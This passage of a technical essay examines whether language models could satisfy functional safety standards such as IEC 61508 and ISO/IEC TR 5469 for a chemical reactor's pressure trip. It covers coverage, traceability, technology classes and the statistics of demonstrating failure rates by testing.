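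*Bounded response time* looks easier. If the developers fix the longest permitted input and cap the number of tokens in the answer, the computation has a known maximum. On a dedicated processor, they could then establish a worst-case time and have the controller shut off the feed if no answer arrives by then. The main obstacle is cost, because a model fast enough for a 500-millisecond trip may need expensive hardware or have to be small. A model that reasons at length before answering would often hit the cap and cause needless shutdowns. If the plant uses a shared service over the internet, only the supplier can control delays in the service, and neither the plant nor the supplier can control delays in the network.

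### Covering the code without testing the model

*Static analysis* examines a program without running it. Tools can check the inference code, which feeds the input through the network, as they would any other software. The developers would probably have to rewrite this code in a restricted subset of a programming language and allocate all its memory at start-up, which is feasible but adds cost.

The guide also requires developers to verify data, including the "correctness of the data values", and a language model's weights are data. A reviewer can check a pressure limit against the specification, but no document states what each weight should be. A tool can confirm that the file is complete and that every weight lies within the permitted range, but it has no correct values to compare the weights with, so the obstacle to verifying them is one of principle.

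*Structural coverage* has the same weakness, and a high score could easily mislead. In the conventional trip, the decisions are branches in the code, such as the comparison with 20 bar, and a test that takes a branch exercises that decision. Inference code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input. One prompt may execute nearly all of it, and a few more, such as an empty prompt and one that exceeds the length limit, would cover most of the remaining branches.

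Suppose a developer trains two models of the same design, one to shut off the feed when the reactor overheats and the other to open it further. Both run on identical inference code, so the same prompts give both the same coverage. That coverage could be 100 per cent even by the SIL 4 measure, although the second model would burst the vessel. Coverage of the inference code shows that the tests have exercised the arithmetic, but not what the model has learned to do.

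Counting each unit inside the network as a branch that tests must switch on and off would make the coverage score depend on the weights. But testers would still not know which units should be on when the reactor overheats, so they could reach full coverage without checking any decision that matters.

### Evidence in the supplier's hands

*Configuration control* is easy when the plant keeps the model's weights on its own computer, because the engineers can calculate a checksum of the file and refuse updates. If the plant can reach the model only through the supplier's service, the engineers depend on the supplier to keep the same version available and leave its settings alone.

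However, the 61508 Association's guide requires developers to be able to rebuild every earlier version, not just store the file, and to keep master copies of the software and its documentation for as long as the released version is in operation. Rebuilding a model means repeating its training, which takes the original data, the training program and its settings. The plant has none of these, even if the supplier lets anyone download the weights. Even with access to the training materials, repeating the training of a large model could cost far more than the reactor's whole safety system, and small differences in the computation may still produce different weights.

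*Qualified tools* raise a similar problem. The standard puts development tools into three classes. A text editor is in class T1 because its output does not reach the finished program. A tool for measuring test coverage is in T2 because it can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one. Class T3 is for tools such as compilers, whose output contributes to "the executable code (including data)". By that definition, the software that trains a model is a T3 tool, since it produces the weights. A model that drafts the code of a conventional trip would also be in T3.

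A T3 tool has to conform to its documentation, and each new version must be qualified again. Even a change in a compiler's optimisation setting counts as a significant modification of the safety software, so compressing a model's weights to make it run faster should count as one too. Engineers can validate a compiler with test programs because a program's source code determines what the compiled version should do. With the supplier's cooperation and enough money, they could also test whether a training program does its arithmetic correctly. But they cannot validate the finished model this way, even in principle, because no documentation can state which weights a given collection of text should produce.

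The supplier also has most of the information needed for a *safety manual*, which IEC 61508 requires for any existing software that becomes part of a safety function. The manual must state the assumptions behind safe use, the outstanding faults, the constraints on whoever installs the software, and how the software behaves when something goes wrong. A plant could work out some of this by testing the model, but it could not find out what the supplier removed from the training data, which examples the supplier added late to correct an earlier fault, or how often other customers have reported similar failures. The guide prohibits using software in a safety-related system if no evidence is available to support its assessment.

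Contracts can solve part of this. Makers of safety controllers show their trade secrets to a certifier in confidence, while the customer sees only the certificate and the manual. A language model supplier could do the same, and could charge for keeping one version unchanged for ten years or more. But even with full access to the training data, records and weights, a certifier would have no way to trace a requirement through them.

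### The top levels for aircraft and cars

DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, sets objectives that developers must meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 26 at Level D, where a failure would have minor effects, and 71 at Level A, where it could be catastrophic and the failure rate may be at most 10⁻⁹. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B's 69, but the number that someone independent must check rises from 21 to 33. MC/DC is mandatory at Level A, according to LDRA, whereas IEC 61508 highly recommends it at SIL 4 and lets developers argue for an exception.

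ISO 26262 is closer to IEC 61508 in this respect. Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles* shows that MC/DC is highly recommended only at ASIL D, and that developers whose coverage is too low may give a rationale instead of adding tests. Rapita Systems lists fault injection and measurement of memory and processor time as other tests that become highly recommended at ASIL D. A language model could undergo both. Meeting the MC/DC requirement for its inference code would reveal little about its weights, whether the model is used in a car, an aircraft or a reactor.

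### Do these techniques show that software is safe?

None of the techniques measures how often software fails. A program can have perfect coverage and still have the wrong pressure limit, and IEC 61508 contains no formula that converts branch coverage into a PFD below 0.001. If the techniques are only indirect evidence of a low failure rate, perhaps other evidence could replace them for a language model.

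In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) answers an engineer who objects that no prescribed measures exist for the integrity of a language model and that even its creators find its behaviour a mystery. Jones replies that the same can be said about humans. The thread also includes the complaint that a safety case may have no predictive power beyond experts' opinion that following the prescribed rigour should be enough. Jones says this sounds like the present situation for systems without a language model.

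Aviation provides some support for this. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center set out to write down why following DO-178C should give enough confidence in safety. Their report, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the justification in DO-178C as implicit. IEC 61508 also allows some other evidence. Developers may depart from a highly recommended technique if they explain why, and The 61508 Association's guide accepts alternatives that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate.

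Engineers who defend the techniques can reply that indirect evidence may still be good. Each technique targets a known kind of mistake, such as the "and" that should have been an "or", and anyone can follow how it works. After a failure, engineers can find the wrong line, correct it and work out which other parts of the program the change affects. Retraining a model to correct one answer may change others that nobody thought to check.

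The comparison with humans also supports Jones's argument less than it seems to, because operators typically receive credit for a risk reduction factor of only 10, the lower limit of SIL 1.

Direct evidence becomes harder to collect as the levels rise. At SIL 4, the 61508 Association's guide expects probabilistic testing, in which testers estimate a failure rate from many trials, but it says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability in practice. The argument at that level rests mostly on the indirect techniques, and developers who cannot apply them to a model have little other evidence to offer. Jones's argument is much stronger at SIL 1, where R1 already allows field trials and the PFD may be as high as 0.1, which is high enough for failures to show up in a manageable number of tests. The developers would still need a specification for the reactor model, because without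 one the testers could not tell which of its decisions were failures.

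## What do the functional safety standards say about machine learning?

The requirements described so far apply to any software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also covers artificial intelligence specifically, in its table of techniques for designing software architecture. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an older Analog Devices blog post, the table lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

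A developer can still try to justify using AI at SIL 2, because "not recommended" is not a ban. Few assessors are likely to be lenient, since they would be approving something the committee advised against. At SIL 1 the developer does not have to provide this justification, but the other software requirements still apply.

Engineers disagree about what the line covers. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and nearby entries in the table, such as error-detecting codes and graceful degradation, are mostly ways for a program to cope with faults while it runs. Read narrowly, the line covers something like a trip that loses its pressure sensor and uses AI to estimate the pressure from the temperature and the flow, but not a trained model that decides when to shut off the feed. Analog Devices reads it broadly, as guidance on any use of AI in a safety function, although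 its post also mentions a more favourable remark in another volume about AI in diverse channels. Some engineers apply the line even to AI that only runs diagnostics.

The narrow interpretation fits the wording better, but a developer would gain little by getting it accepted. A committee that distrusted AI to correct one bad reading probably did not intend to allow AI to make the whole decision. A model exempt from this line would also still have to meet the requirements on specification, traceability and modular design, which are the harder obstacle.

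### The third edition

The next edition does not fully settle how the standard applies to AI. IEC registered the final text of Part 3, the software volume, on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November, but the volume was still unpublished in mid-November. IEC (2026) does not mention AI in its list of changes to Part 3. For Part 1, which covers general requirements, it lists a clarification of the scope on AI, with references to external guidance.

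The draft of Part 1 that went to a vote in 2025, IEC (2025), makes this clarification by sorting software into three *technology classes*. The standard applies to class I on its own, and to class II with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft mentions class III only in a note, which allows SILs to be used for the hardware that runs it. If the published text keeps this wording, a manufacturer could have the processor running a class III model assessed for SIL 2, but the standard would provide no way to assess the model's decisions.

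In the corresponding draft of Part 3, IEC dealt with AI only by referring to outside guidance. The 2010 line may therefore have gone, but neither the draft's list of changes nor the final version's mentions its removal. Part 3 also has an annex on "data driven systems". Judging by its headings in the draft, the annex covers configurable parameters, such as the pressure limit an engineer enters for a particular plant, rather than machine learning.

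### Usage levels and technology classes

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of January 2024 whose text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A technical report contains guidance, not requirements, but Ladkin (2024) cautions in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts still take such documents as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be.

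The scheme in TR 5469 depends on two judgements. Engineers first decide what the AI does in relation to the safety system, which gives a *usage level*.

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | Deciding when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Checking the trip's pressure sensor for signs of wear |
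| B1 | Helps only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | Writing the trip's logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decision by the function | Helping to design a display for the operator |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Setting the flow of cooling water |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation | Writing shift reports on a separate computer |

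A model that explains alarms is harder to classify. It is probably A2 if the operator's response counts as part of a safety function, and C otherwise.

Engineers then assign the technology a class according to how far known methods can show that it is safe. In class I, existing standards are enough. An example would be a formula that a computer has fitted to past data, with four coefficients that a chemist can check against the known behaviour of the reaction. In class II, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify methods for the rest. In class III, engineers can't identify methods to fill the gaps in existing standards.

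One product may contain several classes. In the report's example, the C++ libraries underneath a neural network are class I, because a reviewer can inspect them like any other code, and the deep learning model on top is more likely class II or III.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Use existing standards | Work out an appropriate set of requirements for the application | No known properties and methods reduce the risk enough |
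| Level D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must also finish learning before it goes into use, while at level D alone it may continue learning during use.

The table is the committee's example of a classification and contains no SILs. A system must reach the same level of safety with or without AI, so the SIL still comes from the risk analysis. A developer with a class II model therefore has to find methods strong enough for SIL 1 in one plant and SIL 3 in another, and the table doesn't show which methods are strong enough for each SIL.

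The report treats level C more strictly than it seems to. Its example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the *demand rate*, which is how often the safety system has to act. A model that runs the reactor's cooling does this. If the model is class III, it falls in the cell with no known solution, even with the trip and the relief valve in place. Yet IEC 61511 lets a company use an ordinary, unrated control system in the same position.

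Level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, and the model could have one even with the trip and the valve in place. Suppose the model lets the reactor overheat once a year, where the old control loop did so once in ten years. The trip and the valve work as well as before, but the expected number of bursts in 100,000 years rises from 2 to 20. Bringing it back to 2 would take a trip with a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. A designer who assumes the worse rate from the start, has evidence that the model stays within it and installs the stricter trip has a good case for disregarding the model's class. The plant would have to make that case itself, because the table doesn't cover it.

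### What a class II system has to show

For class II, TR 5469 divides the development of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it (training) and producing outputs. At each stage, the developers choose the properties they want, identify what could undermine them, select methods to address those problems and set acceptance criteria. Egawa and Mariani give robustness, interpretability and verifiability as examples of properties. One of their questions about verifiability is how to determine when verification is complete.

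Suppose a small neural network monitors a camera image of the reactor's vent and shuts off the feed if it detects a flame. For the first stage, the developers might require pictures taken at night, in rain and through steam. For the second, they might check that training on the steam pictures has not made the network worse at night. For the third, they would set a limit on missed flames. Because a score on a set of pictures is not enough by itself, they would then have to argue that this limit is consistent with the tolerable risk for the plant, under a principle such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

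The report also reviews factors that make the argument harder to make, including the degree of automation, the opacity of the model, vague specifications, malicious inputs, unreliable hardware and immature technology. Two of its warnings about verification concern problems other than traceability and coverage.

One difficulty is that engineers cannot separate the effects of their precautions. In a conventional system, each hazard has its own protection, and engineers can usually test one protection without affecting another. In a trained model, examples added to deal with rain may change how the network reacts to steam. After each new precaution, the test results for all the earlier ones may therefore no longer be valid.

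The other is *drift*, in which conditions change while the model stays the same. A plant may replace a sensor with a new type that has a slightly different bias voltage, so the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Or the inputs may look the same while the right answer changes. In the report's example, a machine now runs faster, so a distance from the operator that used to be safe no longer is.

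### Where a language model belongs

The program that runs a language model's calculations could be class I, but the trained weights could not, because nobody can check them against engineering knowledge. The weights would be class II or class III, depending on the task.

A general-purpose model that reads the reactor's measurements and the operators' log and decides when to shut off the feed currently belongs in class III. Its specification is vague, and the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that vagueness can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. Training the model further to judge odd smells better may also change how it judges conflicting sensors. Its inputs also drift easily, for example when a new shift supervisor uses different abbreviations in the log. No known set of additional methods deals with all these problems for a model this broad.

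A much narrower task could plausibly bring a model into class II. For example, the model might read each log entry and answer only whether it reports a smell of gas. Engineers could agree on the right answer for nearly every entry, collect thousands of entries and count the model's misses. TR 5469 points to a precedent in standards for protective sensors, which divide "detect a person" into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. These requirements apply to any detection technology. The developers would still have to keep the weights fixed, monitor for drift and show that nothing else in a log entry can change the answer.

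A model's class can change over time. The report's judgment about class III is as of "the time of publication", and a new verification method could move a model from class III to class II without any change to its weights.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 assumes a picture of AI that does not fit one of AI's earliest safety-related uses. In this picture, a model stores knowledge about some subject, and an ordinary algorithm queries the model and turns its answers into an output such as a prediction. Existing standards can then cover the algorithm, and only the model needs new methods.

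The counterexample is *adaptive control*, in which a learning system adjusts how a machine responds. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered it towards Sioux City by varying engine thrust. NASA later flew an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, on engine thrust alone. The pilots used the controls as they normally would, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. The network had been trained beforehand and kept learning in flight.

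That aircraft has no equivalent of the ordinary algorithm in the picture. The network sends commands to the engines, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Because an adaptive controller is one of the main things the aircraft's safety depends on, Ladkin objects in particular to the claim, in one passage, that the algorithm is like a software library and has no functional safety role.

Part of the objection is to wording that is not in the published report. Ladkin quotes a division into "an algorithm and a model", but the published text divides AI into a model and its parameters. A neural network and its weights fit that description well, whether they produce a prediction or a thrust command. The point about feedback still holds. According to a note in the report, its diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that change the real-world situation. The MD-11's network could not have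 been at any level from A1 to C, because it kept learning.

Ladkin sets language models aside, but the distinction also applies to them. A model that answers an operator's question about an alarm is close to the oracle. A model that adjusts the cooling water, reads the new temperature and adjusts again is closer to the MD-11. Each mistake it makes changes the conditions it must respond to next, so a list of questions and correct answers is a poor test of how it will perform.

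For oracles, Ladkin suggests finding out which queries will arise and whether the model answers them accurately. Separately, a model is *traceable* if it can produce a chain of reasoning that shows why an answer is justified. A language model will readily produce text that looks like such reasoning, but TR 5469 cautions that a clear and coherent account of a decision may be inaccurate or incomplete, so an assessor could not accept the explanation as evidence without checking it some other way.

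### The successor to TR 5469

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to supply the additional requirements for class II. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the international AI and functional safety committees is writing it. Like TR 5469, it covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. It applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

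Part 3 of the series, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Further drafting and voting normally follow that stage. If the rest of the series is no further along, the third edition of IEC 61508 will be published before the document it relies on for class II systems, and assessors will have to judge those systems from TR 5469 and their own experience in the meantime.

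### Cars, aircraft and railways

Analog Devices found no mention of AI in the first edition of ISO 26262, the automotive standard, although AI was already widespread in new car technology. It reasoned that car makers would then, in theory, fall back on the line in IEC 61508. Car makers have since had more specific documents. ISO 21448 deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*, which includes harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough, such as a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair. This idea suits language models, which can give wrong answers without malfunctioning. The standard also has an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles.

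The aircraft industry has a joint project, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 under its earlier number, AS6983, as a process standard for developing and certifying safety-related aeronautical products that implement AI.

The railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to the standard, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. Comments closed on 26 June, and publication is due in April 2027. The amendment adds no technical requirements, but it names large language models as a form of AI that can write code from a specification in ordinary language, derive test cases from requirements or draft documentation.

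The CENELEC draft's table of architecture techniques covers functions that operate at run time, such as a model running on a train. It does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code, so a language model can be a development tool, subject to the usual tool classes T1 to T3. For cloud-based tools, the draft suggests measures such as keeping local copies and recording the versions of any models that change, so that engineers can reproduce the result years later.

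The draft describes four challenges in using machine learning at run time that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development. Developers have to ensure that the training data are complete enough, verify software whose structure they cannot analyse, confirm that it has learned the correct function, and deal with adversarial attacks. According to the text reproduced by iTeh Standards, the main advantage of most machine learning, its ability to handle cases that nobody defined beforehand, also makes it hard to validate that the software has learned the correct function.

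The CENELEC railway draft and TR 5469 differ on a language model that writes the logic of a conventional trip. TR 5469 classes this use as level B1 and puts a class III model in the same table cell as one that operates the trip itself. The railway draft's approach makes more sense if people check the result, because an engineer can review the logic line by line and test it as if a colleague had written it. This argument is weaker if the same model also writes the tests, since one misreading of the specification could produce both the wrong logic and a test that passes it. The draft's guidance on support tools therefore covers validating their output and keeping roles independent.

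## Can testing alone show that a language model fails rarely enough?

Developers who cannot trace a requirement through a model's weights can still run the model and count its mistakes. This would give them direct evidence of how often the model fails, and none of the development techniques in IEC 61508 provides such evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate a matching figure for the function's software. They think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few.

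Counting a model's errors helps only if they can be included in the same calculation as hardware failures, such as a sticking valve. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that they can. In their view, a risk analysis treats any control system as a black box, so an AI system with a safety task needs a SIL too. A trained model is a statistical fit to data and will make some wrong decisions, so they would reserve part of the allowance for random failures to cover them. This makes the standard's distinction between random and systematic failure less clear, but it gives testers a target. If the sensor and the valve account for 0.01 of the reactor trip's required PFD of 0.02, the model may fail on at most one demand in 100.

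### The zero-failure rule

Suppose testers give the model *n* independent demands, each a simulated case in which it ought to shut off the feed. If its true PFD is *p*, it handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad model can therefore pass by luck. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below *p*, testers need enough demands that a model with a PFD of *p* or worse would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. For a confidence *C*, the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives

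*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

At 95 per cent confidence, *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. Ladkin (2015) gives the same counts, rounded, in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, and replaces 3 with 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence.

| PFD to demonstrate | Level | Demands, no failure, 95% | Demands, no failure, 99% | Demands, one failure allowed, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
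| Below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

These numbers are small for software that runs in a simulator. If each demand takes ten seconds, a hundred copies of the model can complete the 29,956 demands for SIL 4 in about 50 minutes.

A model needs to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. A model with a true PFD of 0.005, half the SIL 2 limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 demands without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, it needs a PFD of about 0.00035.

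Testers who expect an occasional mistake can use a plan that allows one failure, as in the last column, but it requires about 58 per cent more demands. They have to choose the plan before they start. If they planned 299 demands, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473, a model with a PFD of 0.01 could pass with either no failures in 299 demands or one in 473, and the confidence would drop to about 92 per cent.

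If the developers correct the fault instead, the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only long running without a failure gives confidence that it has not. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time, and rose only to 1,054 after nearly twelve times as much running.

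### Failures per hour and the limits of testing

For a function that works continuously, the rule gives the number of hours it must run without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, this is about 3 divided by the target hourly failure rate, or 300,000 hours (34 years) for SIL 1 and 300 million hours (34,000 years) for SIL 4. A thousand simulated plants running side by side at normal speed would take 12.5 days for SIL 1, four months for SIL 2, 3.4 years for SIL 3 and 34 years for SIL 4.

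Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing alone cannot feasibly show that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. They considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in ten hours of operation. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems were then so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten.

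Butler and Finelli found an exception that suits protective functions like the pressure trip. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They doubted this would often help, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also check every answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how confident a person should be in a program after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure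 must first see the program run for a billion hours without one.

Computing had become much cheaper by 2011. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, so doubts about the simulator and about how results are judged matter more. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴, although others often cite them for one. Their 1993 paper does mention a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume a PFD below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Some practitioners they respect refuse to assign failure probabilities to design faults at all, seeing this as a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists anyway and that probability is the natural way to argue about it.

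For a rarely needed function, then, the difficulty is in the assumptions behind the number of demands and no longer in the number itself, even at SIL 4.

### What assessors already believe

A short test can be enough if assessors have good reasons to trust a program before testing starts. *Conservative Bayesian* methods use those reasons without requiring assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors state one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case that fits those beliefs. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one method that combines test results with evidence that a program has no faults.

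A simplified version shows the effect. Let *θ* be the assessors' probability that the program has no dangerous fault. In the worst case, a faulty program has a PFD just above the limit *p*. After *n* demands without a failure, the confidence that the PFD is within the limit is at least

*θ* ÷ (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

| Initial belief that the program is fault-free | Demands needed for 95% confidence in a PFD of 0.01 or better |
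|---|---|
| 90% | 75 |
| 50% | 293 |
| 10% | 512 |
| 1% | 751 |

An assessor who has read every line of a short trip program might defend a 90 per cent belief that it never fails. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, and large models are known to make mistakes, so the figure for a general-purpose model should be close to zero. At exactly zero, no number of test demands can produce any confidence. Assessors could start from a weaker belief, for example that the PFD is probably below 0.001, but they would need evidence for that too. The method helps most with simple programs, which already have other evidence in their favour.

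### Do the tests match the plant?

The zero-failure rule assumes that each kind of demand makes up the same share of the tests as it does of demands at the plant. The PFD is the average failure probability across all kinds of demand, weighted by how often each occurs in the operational profile. Suppose the reactor model fails on 1 in 1,000 plain pressure rises, but on 8 in 100 demands that require it to interpret the operators' log. At a plant where one demand in ten involves the log, the PFD is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0089, which is in the SIL 2 band. At a plant where half the demands involve the log, the PFD is 0.0405, which is only in the SIL 1 band.

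Operators seldom know their plant's demand profile, because real demands are rare. The reactor's cooling fails dangerously once in ten years, so after thirty years its owner has about three examples. Engineers must construct the rest of the profile from a hazard analysis and a process simulator. If the simulator omits 1 per cent of real demands, and the model fails on all of those, the PFD is at least 0.01 however many simulated demands the model passes. For a SIL 4 claim, the demands that the simulator omits and the model fails on must therefore make up fewer than one in 10,000 real demands, and three examples cannot confirm that.

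Small differences between the test record and future use can matter. Ladkin insists that the inputs in both must have an identical distribution, and gives the example of software that stops performing its critical function when a certain combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The supplier's records usually leave out that combination, so a customer whose plant sometimes produces it will see failures that the statistics did not predict. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

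With a language model, any unusual phrase in a log might have a similar effect, and no list of such phrases exists. (If someone chooses the phrase in order to mislead the model, the operational profile no longer describes the inputs, and the counts above don't apply.)

### One model, many failure rates

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this reasoning to language models in general. The November 2026 paper is an argument based on published results, with no new experiment. Its main numerical example comes from the earlier study that introduced the HIP-LLM method. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 per cent on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. A simple weighted average gives a failure rate of about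 13 per cent for a user who takes 90 per cent of tasks from the easier set, and about 41 per cent for a user with the opposite mix. The study's mixes were illustrative and were not based on measurements of what people ask.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tests than GPT-4o, but the argument still holds as long as a model handles some kinds of demand better than others. Its supplier then cannot put a single PFD on a data sheet for every customer to use. Each plant has to derive its own PFD, using its own definition of failure.

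Testers can avoid depending on the mix by testing each kind of demand separately. If the failure probability is below 0.01 for every kind, the PFD is below 0.01 for every mix. With twenty kinds, this takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 demands, which is still cheap to run.

Testing each kind of demand separately does not solve the problem of variation within a kind. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. A conventional trip responds to a reading of 21 bar in the same way whatever the layout of the message. The 299 demands of each kind would have to include the abbreviations, misspellings and layouts that operators use, in realistic proportions.

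### Are the demands independent?

Testers can easily produce 30,000 prompts by writing 300 scenarios and having another program reword each one a hundred times. If the model passes either every wording of a scenario or none, the test has only 300 independent demands and supports a PFD below 0.01, not below 0.0001. In practice, the effective number would probably fall between 300 and 30,000, and Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Statistical methods for correlated tests exist, but they require a record of which prompts came from the same scenario.

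Memory can also link one demand to the next. Ladkin explains that the simple formulas fit software that returns to a defined starting state after each demand, as some nuclear protection systems do. They fit an operating system poorly, because what it does now may depend on everything that has happened since it started. A language model with fixed weights starts from the same state each time if the plant clears its context after every demand. A model that keeps notes from one shift to the next does not, because the notes become part of every later input.

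### Does someone notice every failure?

The formulas use the number of failures, so testers have to recognise failures when they occur. If the people or programs that judge the answers miss half of the wrong ones at random, 299 demands with no detected failures support a PFD below 0.02 rather than below 0.01. Testers could make up for this by doubling the number of demands.

They cannot make up for a shared misunderstanding in that way. If the model and its judge both take "vent lifted" in a log to mean routine maintenance, the judge will approve every wrong answer of this kind. The risk is greatest when the judge is another language model. Zhao lists biases of such judges, including a preference for long answers and for their own. Human participants also overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions, in a study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao cites.

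For the reactor, a good process simulator can check the model's answer in many cases by calculating whether the vessel would have burst. Where the right answer depends on reading the log, engineers have to supply it. At one minute per case, labelling 299 cases takes five hours, but labelling 29,956 takes 500 hours, and more if two engineers check each one. Labelling therefore makes testing for SIL 3 and SIL 4 expensive, even though running the model costs little.

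Testers also need cases in which nothing is wrong. A model that always shuts off the feed would pass every test in the table, because PFD measures only failures to act.

### Is the tested version the one in use?

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. According to Zhao, this includes the weights, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, any documents the model retrieves, the filters, and the way a service routes requests. Changing any of these may change the failure rate. Zhao also cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found large differences between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart.

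Retesting after each change takes less work for a language model than for most safety equipment, because the scenarios and the judging program already exist. But each retest must use new demands. If developers adjust the model until it passes a particular set, that set becomes part of its training and no longer shows how the model handles demands it has not seen.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes a test at 95 per cent confidence one time in 20. If a plant tests 14 such versions in turn, each on new demands, the chance that at least one passes is more than even. An assessor therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

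Success with earlier versions is weaker evidence than it may seem. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts has an expected chance of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) that the next will succeed. After eight good versions, the chance that the ninth will be good is nine in ten, but only if it resembles the others. A new model with a different design and different training data may not resemble them.

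### A record in service instead of a test

A *proven in use* argument applies the same statistics to past operation. Braband and Schäbe require at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, ten times Ladkin's figure. For SIL 4 they require 300 million, the same as Ladkin. In their experience, that many hours are hard to accumulate, but a popular language model could reach these totals within months.

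However, the IEC's specification on reusing software sets conditions that such a model could hardly meet. The supplier must document every combination of inputs that will occur in the new use, and those combinations must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use. The hardware and the demand profile must also be identical. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 post to a system safety mailing list, reports that most experts thought it implausible that companies would have the necessary data for conventional software, even for SIL 2.

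Ladkin and Littlewood explain why this is so hard for complex software. In an operating system's records, nearly every sequence of inputs has occurred once or never. They conclude that the figures would hold only if exactly the same sequences occurred again, which they consider implausible. Mathematically, the old and new inputs only have to come from the same distribution, just as an opinion poll that samples from a population can describe it without interviewing the same people twice. But a supplier still has to show that the distributions match, and when inputs never repeat, the only way is to sort them into groups and compare the groups.

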